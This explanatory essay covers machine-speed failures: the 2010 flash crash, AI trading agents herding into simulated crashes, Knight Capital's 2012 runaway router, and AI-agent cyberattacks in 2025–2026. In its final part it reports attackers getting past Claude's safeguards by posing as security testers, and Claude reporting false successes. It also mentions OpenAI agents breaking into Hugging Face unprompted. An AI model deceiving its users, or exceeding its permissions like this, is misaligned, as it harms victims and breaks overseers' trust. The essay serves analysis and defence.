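In April 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which meant placing orders he intended to cancel so that others would believe many people wanted to sell. According to the CFTC, his program kept up to about $200 million of these sell orders in the E-Mini on 6 May, between a fifth and a third of all the sell orders waiting. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. But his program was off by about 2:40, before the steepest fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. His orders probably helped weaken the market that afternoon, but it is much less likely that they were enough to cause the crash on their own.

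Sarao is relevant here mostly because the regulators' staff spent almost five months reconstructing the afternoon and did not mention him. Berman said the SEC had needed until mid-August just to assemble the share data, and that experts had warned his team that nobody could reconstruct events to the millisecond. Explaining a crash that lasted minutes has taken years, and the explanation is still incomplete.

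### Price spikes too short for anyone to see

For *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and his co-authors searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for sudden spikes and crashes. They counted any case in which a price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 per cent in total, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 cases, or about 14 per trading day.

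They also made the bolder claim that the events changed in character at around the limit of human reactions, which they compared with the roughly 650 milliseconds a chess grandmaster needs to see that a king is in check. Longer events had the spread of sizes familiar from ordinary market movements, with many small ones and a few large ones in a regular proportion. As they included events shorter than about a second, that pattern broke down and the events became much more common. They explained this with a model in which people drop out at short time scales and crowds of programs that share only a few strategies all trade the same way at once.

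If they are right, speed creates a new problem as well as enlarging an old one. But Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon had offered a simpler explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). They examined such events in the four most volatile months of the same period and traced most of them to market rules. American rules require an exchange to respect better prices at other exchanges, but they protect only the best price at each one. A trader who sends an "intermarket sweep order" also takes on the duty of checking the other exchanges, so the exchange that receives the order fills it immediately at one price after another, however far the price has to move.

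One large sweep order can produce ten falling trades in a few milliseconds on its own, so it would meet Johnson's definition without any crowd of programs, even if a person had sent it with a mouse click. An event's short duration shows how fast the exchange's computers filled an order, but it is weak evidence about who or what decided to trade. The sweep-order explanation is better supported because it rests on a known mechanism and on the records of the trades, while Johnson's team inferred the traders' behaviour from prices alone. Crowds of programs could still have caused some of the other events.

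These events may have done little harm. Nobody can step in within a second, but the typical event involved only one stock and a small change in price, so nobody needed to. The fall on 6 May was dangerous because it lasted for minutes and spread between markets.

### AI agents as traders

The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. An AI agent can read the news, interpret it and place an order, and agents from different firms may use the same few models. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024, revised May 2025) uses game theory to work out how such agents would affect a market in trouble.

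In their model every trader chooses whether to stay or to run, for instance by selling or withdrawing money. Staying costs c and brings in b if there is no crisis. Running brings in nothing and costs nothing. A crisis happens if the share of traders who run reaches the market's resilience, so a market with a resilience of 0.4 collapses when 40 per cent of them leave. AI agents always succeed in running. People are slower, and succeed only with probability p. If μ is the fraction of traders that are AI agents, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below

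**θ = (c/b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]**

Suppose that c is half of b and that human traders get out in time in 60 per cent of cases. Then θ is 0.3 with no AI agents, 0.4 if half the traders are AI agents, and 0.5 if all of them are. A market with a resilience of 0.35 would survive if all the traders were human but collapse if half were AI agents, even with the same underlying economy, because traders who can leave quickly give everybody else a reason to leave early too.

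Speed is one of three effects in the paper. The second is that with better information, fewer traders run needlessly from a sound market, but nearly all of them run from a weak one. The third is that shared data and similar models make agents more likely to move together without communicating, which is the form of correlated failure that markets are most exposed to. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that crises that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours, and that human experts cannot supervise AI at that pace.

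The argument's weak point is that the model assumes a gap in speed between people and machines, and the paper does not measure how large that gap is in a real market. If people could get out as reliably as machines, p would be 1 and the fraction of AI agents would make no difference to θ. The model also treats AI as a rational maximiser, which may be a poor description of language models that trade on headlines.

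Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, gave three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, a small holding of shares and a description of the market. In half of the cases, they added one unsourced headline reporting that the company was under investigation. The DeepSeek and Google models sold every time they saw the headline, and the OpenAI model sold in 77 per cent of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

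The researchers then put agents that behaved like these models into a simulated market. Each agent managed 300 shares and made a decision once every four minutes, a pace the researchers had measured in a published trading agent. The fake headline caused a crash of at least 5 per cent in 2 per cent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92 per cent of runs with 200. With 300 agents, it did so in every run, whichever model the agents imitated. These agents were extremely slow by the standards of 2010, and a person could easily have kept pace with any one of them. The market crashed because hundreds of them sold everything within the same four minutes.

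Another run shows how much this concentration matters. The simulated price fell by 2.6 per cent when an ordinary seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, but by about 9.6 per cent when 400 agents, holding the same number of shares between them, sold after the headline.

The agents could also deepen a crash that started elsewhere. The researchers simulated a fall of 9.2 per cent, about the size of the one in 2010, and 400 DeepSeek agents deepened it to 17.3 per cent because they sold as their losses grew. When the same agents decided every minute, the fall reached 35.9 per cent. Agents based on the OpenAI model made no difference because they did not sell on falling prices alone. A market with a mix of models should therefore be safer than one where everyone uses the same model, at least in a fall that begins without news.

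Controls outside the model worked best. A rule that froze the agents' orders after a sharp fall, without waiting for the model, cut the headline crash from about 9.6 to 1.1 per cent. It also produced false alarms, at rates between about one every two hours and two or three an hour, depending on the model. A simulated version of the pause that American exchanges adopted after 2010 never started in 300 headline runs. It compares the price with its five-minute average, and the agents sold gradually enough to pull that average down too. Automatic stop-loss sales were worse than no control. Each sale pushed other agents past their own limits, and in 400 of 450 simulated shocks the price fell by more than half.

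The study simulated a thinly traded share, using very simple agents that all ran on one model and held the same stock. Far more agents would be needed to have the same effect in a market as deep as Procter & Gamble's. The results are better evidence of how such a crash could work than of how likely it is. The study's review of 15 academic designs for trading agents is more direct evidence about precautions. None of the 15 papers described a way to halt trading without first consulting the language model, and none of the seven that released their code enforced a loss limit outside the model. These designs are research prototypes, and a firm trading real money may well add its own limits.

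Agents might also learn to act together without sharing a model. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, review experiments by Dou and colleagues in which programs that learn by trial and error kept profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication, and in some conditions learned to ride price bubbles together. They also describe a precedent from August 2007 that didn't involve modern AI. One or more large funds had to sell quickly, and many unconnected funds suffered heavy losses because they had independently bought similar shares.

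Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the US House financial services committee sent the chair of the SEC 13 questions, some about herding and correlated decisions by AI agents that trade through registered brokers. By September, the brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for such agents. A survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer found that 72 per cent of American banks lacked kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting the models' failures. To judge the danger from Robinhood's accounts, a regulator would need to know how many depend on the same model and hold the same shares, since 150,000 agents with different models and holdings could threaten any one share less than a few hundred identical agents.

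## Knight Capital's 45 minutes in 2012

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software bought and sold millions of shares that no customer had ordered. Unlike the flash crash, which involved many firms on several markets, this failure came from one company, whose staff could have disconnected the faulty system at any time. They knew within minutes that something was wrong, but the trading continued for about 45 minutes.

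Knight was based in Jersey City and accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the fullest account of its failure. The order settled the SEC's case against Knight, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### An old function on the eighth server

The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August. The SEC had approved it only on 3 July. According to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), the programme was partly meant to take business away from Knight. To let its customers take part, Knight rewrote some of the code in its order router, software that received each customer's order and split it into smaller ones to send to the exchanges.

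The new code was supposed to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. A marker in an order, called a flag, had once switched Power Peg on, and Knight's programmers reused the flag for the new function. This was safe only if every server had the new code, because a server with the old code would run Power Peg when it received an order with the flag.

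Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier place in the router's code and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, if anything switched the function on, it would send orders indefinitely.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required it. Installing in stages, a practice CrowdStrike later adopted to catch faulty files early, did not expose the mistake, presumably because no orders with the flag arrived until the exchange's programme opened.

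On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. If a customer wanted 500 shares, these servers bought 500 and stopped, while the eighth kept buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the order was filled but did not pass this information to the router.

In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. It averaged about 19,000 trades for each order and nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not have and would need to buy back.

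The trades lost money partly because Knight pushed prices up while buying and down while selling, then had to reverse those trades on worse terms. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced reported in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that Goldman Sachs agreed to take over the shares at a discount.

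### How the staff responded

The first warnings were 97 automatic emails that an internal system sent to a group of Knight staff between about 8:01 am and the market's opening at 9:30. The system was responding to some customers' orders for early trading, and the emails referred to the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. Power Peg was the function that was about to cause the trouble, but Knight had stopped using it nine years earlier, so someone who read an email might not have recognised the name.

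When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the firm's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not show limits or send automatic alerts. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong that morning. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the position was coming from.

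Exchange officials also noticed the problem and phoned Knight at about 9:35, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), but Knight's traders and their supervisors struggled to find which of their systems was at fault. Detection therefore took five minutes at most, and Knight spent nearly all of the remaining 40 minutes on the later parts of the response, mainly on understanding the fault.

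Knight had no procedure for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the fault while the router kept trading. Two people told Bloomberg News that staff searched through eight sets of software before they found the cause (*Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*). A source quoted in Fox Business' *Did Weak Controls Contribute to Knight's Trading Loss?* said that no single person was in charge of dealing with the incident.

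At some point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. The order gives no reason, but reverting the most recent change is a standard remedy when an update seems to have caused trouble. The previous version contained Power Peg, and customers' orders still carried the flag, so the seven servers that had been working correctly began to do what the eighth was doing. In the formula for a fixed number of instances, the rollback raised N from one to as many as eight.

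The order also does not give the time of this mistake. Silver-Greenberg and her colleagues cite figures for all trading on the New York exchange. Trading was 12 per cent above its recent average in the first minute and 116 per cent above it in the third. It peaked at 9:58, at six times the average, and was nearly back to normal by 10:15. The late peak would fit a correction that made things worse about halfway through, but it could also have come from more customer orders reaching the eighth server as the morning went on.

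Accounts of how the trading was finally stopped come from unnamed sources. Fox Business reported that both Knight and the exchange had to act to stop it. The *Journal* reported that the exchange phoned several times before deciding to shut the firm off.

### What five minutes would have cost

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. Knight had survived a smaller mistake the previous October, when one of its trading desks used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million.

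The true rate varied. Trading was much lighter in the first few minutes than at 9:58, so a stop at 9:35 would probably have saved more than the average suggests. A smaller holding would also have been easier to sell without moving prices. Nobody knew the loss at the time, because it depended on what Knight would get for the shares. The firm first announced a loss of $440 million, as Popper (2012) reported in the *New York Times* the next day. In October it put the figure at $461.1 million, according to Wagner (2012) in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*.

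Knight's staff were in a much better position than the administrators facing Slammer, who would have gained almost nothing from a somewhat faster response. The damage at Knight grew more or less with time, so stopping the router at any moment would have prevented all later trades. The router traded far too fast for a person to check each trade, but no single trade was large enough to matter. Its pace met the earlier definition of machine speed only because the firm took so long to respond.

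### Why most of the trades stood

After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled trades at least 60 per cent away from the earlier price. In September 2010 the SEC (2010) approved clearer rules. If an event affected more than 20 stocks, exchanges would cancel trades at least 30 per cent away from a reference price, unless a separate rule for automatic trading pauses applied.

This threshold was more generous than the one in 2010, but it helped Knight little because most of its trades were at less extreme prices. Exceptions included trades in the software company Wizzard, whose shares had closed at $3.50 and jumped above $14. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012), the exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six.

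Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, defended the decision not to cancel more trades. She said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes, Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reported. To give Knight its money back, the exchanges would have had to take it from the firms and investors on the other side of its trades, who had done nothing wrong. Cancelling more trades would also have revived the doubt about cancellations that kept some buyers away during the flash crash.

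The exchanges had the same kinds of records and powers in 2012 as in 2010, so they could have reversed far more of the damage. The rules left most of the trades in place by design, partly to give firms a reason to control their own systems. An outside authority that can undo an error may not do so for the party that made it.

Knight could not absorb the loss alone, and on 6 August a group of investors supplied $400 million in exchange for most of the company. Knight's shares fell from $10.33 at the close on the day before the failure to $2.84 about two weeks later. The next year Knight merged with Getco, a trading firm that had taken part in the rescue.

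### The market access rule

Since July 2011, Knight had been subject to the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 to prevent such losses. The rule applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or that let customers do so through them. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires these firms to have financial checks that reject certain orders before they enter the market, and to keep those checks under their direct and exclusive control.

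| What the rule requires | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital limit | Some trading groups had limits, but these ignored orders still waiting to trade; no limit for the whole firm could stop orders automatically |
| Reject orders with a wrong price or size, singly or over a short period, and apparent duplicates | The router had no adequate check on its output; a cap on prices did not cover the 212 orders, which arrived before the opening |
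| Keep a written description of the controls | The description was incomplete and partly inaccurate |
| Review the controls every year, with a certificate from the chief executive | Reviews did not consider a fault in the router; the certificate confirmed that Knight had "processes" but not that they met the rule |

The rule also requires firms to block orders that would break other regulations, such as orders from people who may not trade a particular security. Surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after each trade. Unlike the limits in the first two rows, which work without human attention, these reports can only help people notice an error that has already reached the market.

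Knight's existing $2 million limit on the account would have been enough if it had been able to stop orders. The unwanted holdings reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace they would have passed the limit in under a second, and at a hundredth of that pace in less than a minute and a half. A limit that low might have caused false alarms, since the account held trades from several sources, but one a hundred times higher would still have stopped the router within about 80 seconds at the average pace.

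Knight checked for erroneous orders before they reached the router, but this error arose inside it. Comparing the orders that went into the router with those that came out would have exposed the fault at once. The firm also knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they passed a set limit on profit and loss. But when Knight assessed its controls against the rule, it mostly listed the ones it had and confirmed that they worked. Similarly, after the test-data loss in October 2011, it fixed the system that had failed without asking whether other systems could send wrong orders too.

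Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of what it had already lost. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

Some engineers objected to treating the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an engineering blog post, argued that the order cannot serve as a post-mortem, and Allspaw (2019) criticised the hindsight in much of the commentary on Knight. The objection is convincing for claims such as the SEC's that a simple double-check could have averted the whole event, since after any accident someone can name a check that would have prevented it. It is less convincing for the missing capital limit, which would have stopped any fault that built up a large enough position, even if nobody had foreseen a forgotten server.

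### Choosing which switch to press

Silver-Greenberg and her colleagues found other traders baffled that no one had turned the program off. One said he would have been surprised if it had run for even a minute or two. But a switch for a single component helps only if staff know which component has failed, and Knight's staff did not. Their one documented attempt at a repair spread the fault to seven more servers.

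Cutting Knight off from the market would have required no diagnosis. Fox Business reported that the exchange could have blocked all of the firm's orders, but that this would have affected many legitimate ones. Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, later gave the same reason for his doubts about kill switches run by the market, according to IEEE Spectrum's *"Knuckleheads" in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims*. The magazine's writer replied that such a switch might have saved the firm a lot of money.

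When discussing "sacrifice decisions", in which people give up something valuable to protect something more important, Allspaw contrasts Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted its own trading in 2015. Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so disconnecting for the morning would almost certainly have cost less. But the staff had no reliable figure for the loss, and the SEC found that Knight had never given its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They would have had to stop a tenth of American share trading on their own judgement, while they still hoped to find the fault in the next few minutes.

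## Attackers who use AI agents, from November 2025 to December 2026

A company under attack by AI agents cannot shut them down the way Knight's staff could have disconnected their own router at any time, because the agents run on computers and accounts that belong to someone else. The company can block the agents' access to its own systems. The model's supplier can also close the attacker's account, if it notices the misuse and the attacker depends on its service.

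### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude, which it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. It described the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm testing defences, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*.

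Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People made four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to move from scouting to breaking in and which data to take. If the estimate matched hours of labour, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations as before, limited by the 10 to 20 per cent of the work they still had to do themselves.

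The agents made thousands of requests in all, often several a second, according to Anthropic's corrected figures. Anthropic had first published a rate of thousands a second, which an executive at the software company GitLab also gave in TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*. One machine infected with Slammer tried new addresses about a thousand times as fast as the corrected rate. A person can't type several requests a second, but ordinary attack programs passed that rate decades ago. Unlike the agents, those programs could not read each result and choose a sensible next step.

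Claude also made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, since the attackers had to check its output. Attackers can therefore have the same problem as a company reviewer who cannot keep up with the agents she oversees.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and warning the organisations affected. Closing an account takes moments, so nearly all of that time went on investigation, as did most of Knight's 45 minutes.

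Critics objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check its account. *Anthropic's AI Attack Story*, a commentary on the website Stork.AI, criticised the company for publishing no internet addresses, file fingerprints or logs, which security firms usually release so that others can look for the same attacker on their own networks. The complaint is fair, and Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a story that showed both a capable model and a vigilant company. The missing evidence does not make the account false, but the figure of 80 to 90 per cent rests on Anthropic's word, because only Anthropic had the full record of what the attackers typed. The broader claim, that attackers can hand most of an intrusion to agents, has become much easier to believe since other organisations began reporting such attacks in 2026.

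### The rise in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no number for the rise but attributes it to attackers taking up software that directs a group of AI agents through an intrusion. Developers originally wrote these programs for security tests that a system's owner has agreed to. ARTEX received the most attention of these programs.

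The NCSC said such programs had four advantages over a human attacker without them: they worked faster, searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run in large numbers. Attackers reportedly used ARTEX to compromise the European Commission in October. In an advisory on 13 November, the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX.

Anthropic could end GTG-1002's access because the group relied on its service. A year later, according to the NCSC, attackers often ran their agents on cheap open models, which anyone can download, or bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers. No company can ban someone from a model they run on their own computers. The test for a new kind of risk is whether a safeguard has stopped working altogether, and here one has. However, neither the speed nor the number of agents caused this, since an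 attacker with one slow copy of an open model would escape a ban just as easily.

The scale of the rise is hard to measure. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites the security firm Infrawatch, which counted 10,848 services running such programs on 8,105 computers. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* points out that some of these services may belong to legitimate testers, and that the count does not show how many attacks came from them or how many succeeded. The piece applies the same caution to a count from South Korea, where the financial regulator reported 40 hacking incidents at 37 financial companies between 30 September and 3 November. The FBI separately found that attackers had used agent software against South Korean financial institutions, but the regulator did not say that AI played a part in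 all 40 incidents.

The NCSC's annual figures cover the year to the end of August 2026, just before the "marked rise". In that year it received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The next annual review will be the first to show whether the rise produced more serious incidents or mainly more attempts.

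### How fast the attacks were

Several organisations have published times for attacks that involved AI. The figures look comparable but measure different things.

| Case | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, September 2026 | Breaking into one server and taking full control of it | seconds |
| Incident described by Microsoft, November 2026 | From searching for exposed passwords to extracting secrets from a cloud service | 5 minutes |
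| Incident described by the security firm Sysdig, November 2025 | From entering a cloud account to gaining an administrator's powers | under 10 minutes |
| Dutch government laboratory test of ARTEX, 2026 | Taking over an outdated server | 35 minutes |
| Intrusions described by the FBI, November 2026 | Reaching privileged access | under 3 hours in some cases |
| Incident described by Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, September 2026 | An intrusion through several connected systems | under 10 hours |

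Eurasia Review recounts the Microsoft case. The FBI's figure comes from IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026), and the Sysdig and Unit 42 cases come from Vectra AI's *Five AI attacks, the same three blind spots*. Vectra, Sysdig, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products, so they gain when customers worry about fast attacks. Organisations are also more likely to publicise a startlingly fast attack than an ordinary one. The five-minute case shows what can happen, but nobody has published a median time.

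AI agents did not run every attack. Sysdig found signs that the attacker in its case had used language models, but Vectra AI's writer thought this was a person at a keyboard using AI to scout and write code faster. In the much slower Unit 42 case, people set the objectives and agents carried them out. The Sysdig attack was many times faster despite involving less autonomy, probably because it took far fewer steps. The number of systems an attacker has to get through can affect speed more than whether a person or an agent chooses the next command.

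Suppose an organisation needs 30 minutes to respond, as in the earlier example of the deleted customer accounts, and the attacker's first step sets off the alarm. It would respond too late in the first three cases, with five minutes to spare in the fourth, and with hours to spare in the last two. Only some attacks with agents therefore happen at machine speed, and many organisations could still respond in time to more of them by acting faster, which Slammer's victims could not do.

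Many security teams set a target for how soon someone acknowledges an alert, but this measure hides the problem. A Eurasia Review article gives the hypothetical example of a team that meets a five-minute target exactly. In an attack like the one Microsoft described, the data could be gone by the time the analyst opened the alert, and the team would still have met its target.

Cost may matter as much as time. The Dutch laboratory test cost €2, according to *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026), an article from the small news site YAC News. At that price, an attacker could try a thousand servers at once for €2,000 and have the results in little more than half an hour. A person who needed a day for each would take almost three years. Most servers on the internet would be harder to take over than an outdated one in a laboratory, so each success would cost more. But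 if only one €2 attempt in a hundred succeeded, each success would still cost just €200, so attackers could afford to target organisations that were once too small to be worth a skilled person's day.

### The attack on the Dutch vulnerability institute

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a non-profit staffed mainly by volunteer security researchers, who look for flaws in software and warn the people who can fix them. On 21 September 2026, an attacker broke into the institute through its helpdesk software, using two flaws that had no fix.

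DIVD said the attacker took full control of the helpdesk server "in seconds, due to the agentic part of this hack", in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026). From there, the attacker reached other services and copied data. The data included volunteers' DIVD email addresses and possibly their contact details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*.

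DIVD had two main reasons to think an AI agent was responsible. The logs showed the attacker choosing a new step after every action, very quickly and with poor logic. The attacker's scripts also contained notes in which the agent explained why its actions were acceptable, which a human intruder would be unlikely to write. This evidence is persuasive, though a person could plant such notes to mislead investigators. The attack's purpose is also unclear. Help Net Security notes that it may have been part of a larger attack or a test of an AI system's abilities. If it was a test, it would be more like the case that July in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

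DIVD's records show roughly how long people took to respond. The case list published by DIVD CSIRT, the institute's incident response team, shows that it opened a case on 22 September, the day after the attack. On 24 September it opened another for the flaws in the helpdesk software and published its first blog post about the breach. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DIVD noticed the suspicious activity on 24 September, but this is unlikely because staff had presumably noticed it by the time they opened the first case. They may even have noticed within minutes of the attack, but the list gives only dates, not times.

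| Stage | Time since the attack |
|---|---|
| The agent controls the first server | seconds |
| DIVD opens a case | 1 day |
| DIVD opens a case for the software flaws and tells the public about the breach | 3 days |
| DIVD announces how the attacker got in | 9 days |
| The main case is still open | 83 days |

No improvement in staffing would have saved the first server. The institute limited the damage because it had divided its network into separate parts before the attack, so controlling one part did not give the intruder control of the rest. These barriers gave the staff time to stop the intruder from going deeper. In the terms used earlier, they reduced the attack's reach R, which made the response time T matter again.

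Tim Burke, who runs an American company that manages other firms' computer systems, told Infosecurity Magazine that teams should spend the first hour after an attack containing it, while they are still finding out what happened. He added that organisations should decide in advance who may order containment, which Knight had not done.

### Noise and failure

The attack on DIVD was also clumsy. The institute called it "loud and very very messy" and described how the agent spoiled one of its own techniques by running another at the same time. The agent also explained itself at length in its code, which made the investigators' work easier.

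On 20 November, Amazon's security researchers described a campaign against universities in East Asia in which some long attempts failed, according to Eurasia Review. The security company Cyera says most of the agents' actions at Hugging Face also failed.

When an attack fails, an attacker who uses an agent loses a few euros rather than, say, a week of work. But every failed attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, a careful human who makes ten attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of being discovered, while an agent that makes a hundred has a 63 per cent chance. The exhaustive search that the NCSC lists among the agents' strengths therefore also makes them easier to detect. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* likewise notes that the attacks can leave telltale bursts of activity.

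The NCSC warned that the noise may fade if later attack programs put stealth first, which could remove this advantage. An agent instructed to make one attempt an hour against each target would be much harder to spot, but across a thousand targets its owner would still make a thousand attempts an hour. The slow worm that Staniford and his co-authors imagined in 2002 relied on the same principle.

An alarm is also worth little if nobody acts on it, as Knight's unread emails showed.

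The NCSC recommends that defenders place decoys, such as false passwords, where no legitimate user would have reason to go. Anyone who touches one is almost certainly an intruder, so a program can raise the alarm or cut off access without first interpreting a confusing pattern. AI agents are especially likely to find decoys because they search exhaustively, and a decoy also uses up some of the agent's time and budget.

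In an investigation published on 13 November, Amazon used a network of decoy systems to collect the working records of attacking agents. Some of these records described attacks on organisations that Amazon could not observe, and the company kept those claims apart from what it could confirm. It was right to do so, because an agent's own record of a theft is weak evidence until the victim's logs support it. In 2025, Claude had reported false successes to the people who directed it.

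### Old weaknesses and a step change

Two of the NCSC's statements seem hard to reconcile. In its November post, it wrote that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that a typical attacker could already get everything the agents' tools gave him. About a week later, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), whose subtitle refers to the "unrelenting progress" of the most advanced models.

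The November post mostly describes incidents that had already happened, many of them carried out with cheap models and familiar tools. The December post mostly concerns the capability of the most advanced models, which attackers may not yet have used widely. Tests had already suggested a gap between these incidents and what the best models could do. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could each complete a simulated intrusion of many steps without human help. The best models could have improved sharply even as a wave of attacks exploited old weaknesses, particularly if those weaknesses are so common that attackers need nothing better.

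In the NCSC's annual review, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: through a public-facing application, a deceptive message, a valid account in the wrong hands or a remote access service. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, reports in its summary *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) that none of the AI use the agency saw in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible. In a speech reported by ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit "at a scale that was once unimaginable".

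The November finding does not hold for every attack that autumn. The flaws in DIVD's helpdesk software were unknown to its maker and had no fix. In one case in Amazon's report on the East Asian universities, the attacker also discovered and exploited an unknown flaw. Human experts have exploited unknown flaws for decades, so neither case is a new class of attack, but both matter for defence. The NCSC said that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and a large part of good practice is installing fixes promptly. That would have protected Slammer's victims, but it does not protect against flaws that have no fix yet.

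The published accounts of the DIVD attack do not make clear whether the agent found the two flaws or its owner supplied them. If agents can find such flaws for a few euros each, many more organisations will face attacks that updates cannot prevent, and will have to rely on barriers like DIVD's. If such flaws remain rare and expensive, the NCSC's advice to fix the basics will be enough for most victims for some time.

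NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. It also considers it highly likely that AI-powered ransomware, which locks victims' data until they pay, will hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The agency's view therefore implies that an old risk, at a larger scale, can be serious enough to threaten power and food supplies.

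### What defenders can hand to AI

Defenders can use the same models and already benefit greatly from them in some tasks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, used language models to examine more than 17,000 recorded events after the July break-in. According to Cyera's *Agentic attacks are no longer hypothetical*, this cut the time needed to reconstruct what happened from days to hours. Staff at Knight and at Anthropic spent most of their response time working out what was happening, so a tool that shortens this work speeds up the slowest part of the response.

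AI can also find flaws before attackers do. Google's Big Sleep project uses agents to search open-source software, and the GitLab executive writing for TechRadar credits it with finding many previously unknown flaws, which the software's owners could then fix. He concludes that defenders should use agents to counter attackers' agents. GitLab sells software to developers, some of it with AI features, so he is not neutral, but the example does support using agents to find flaws.

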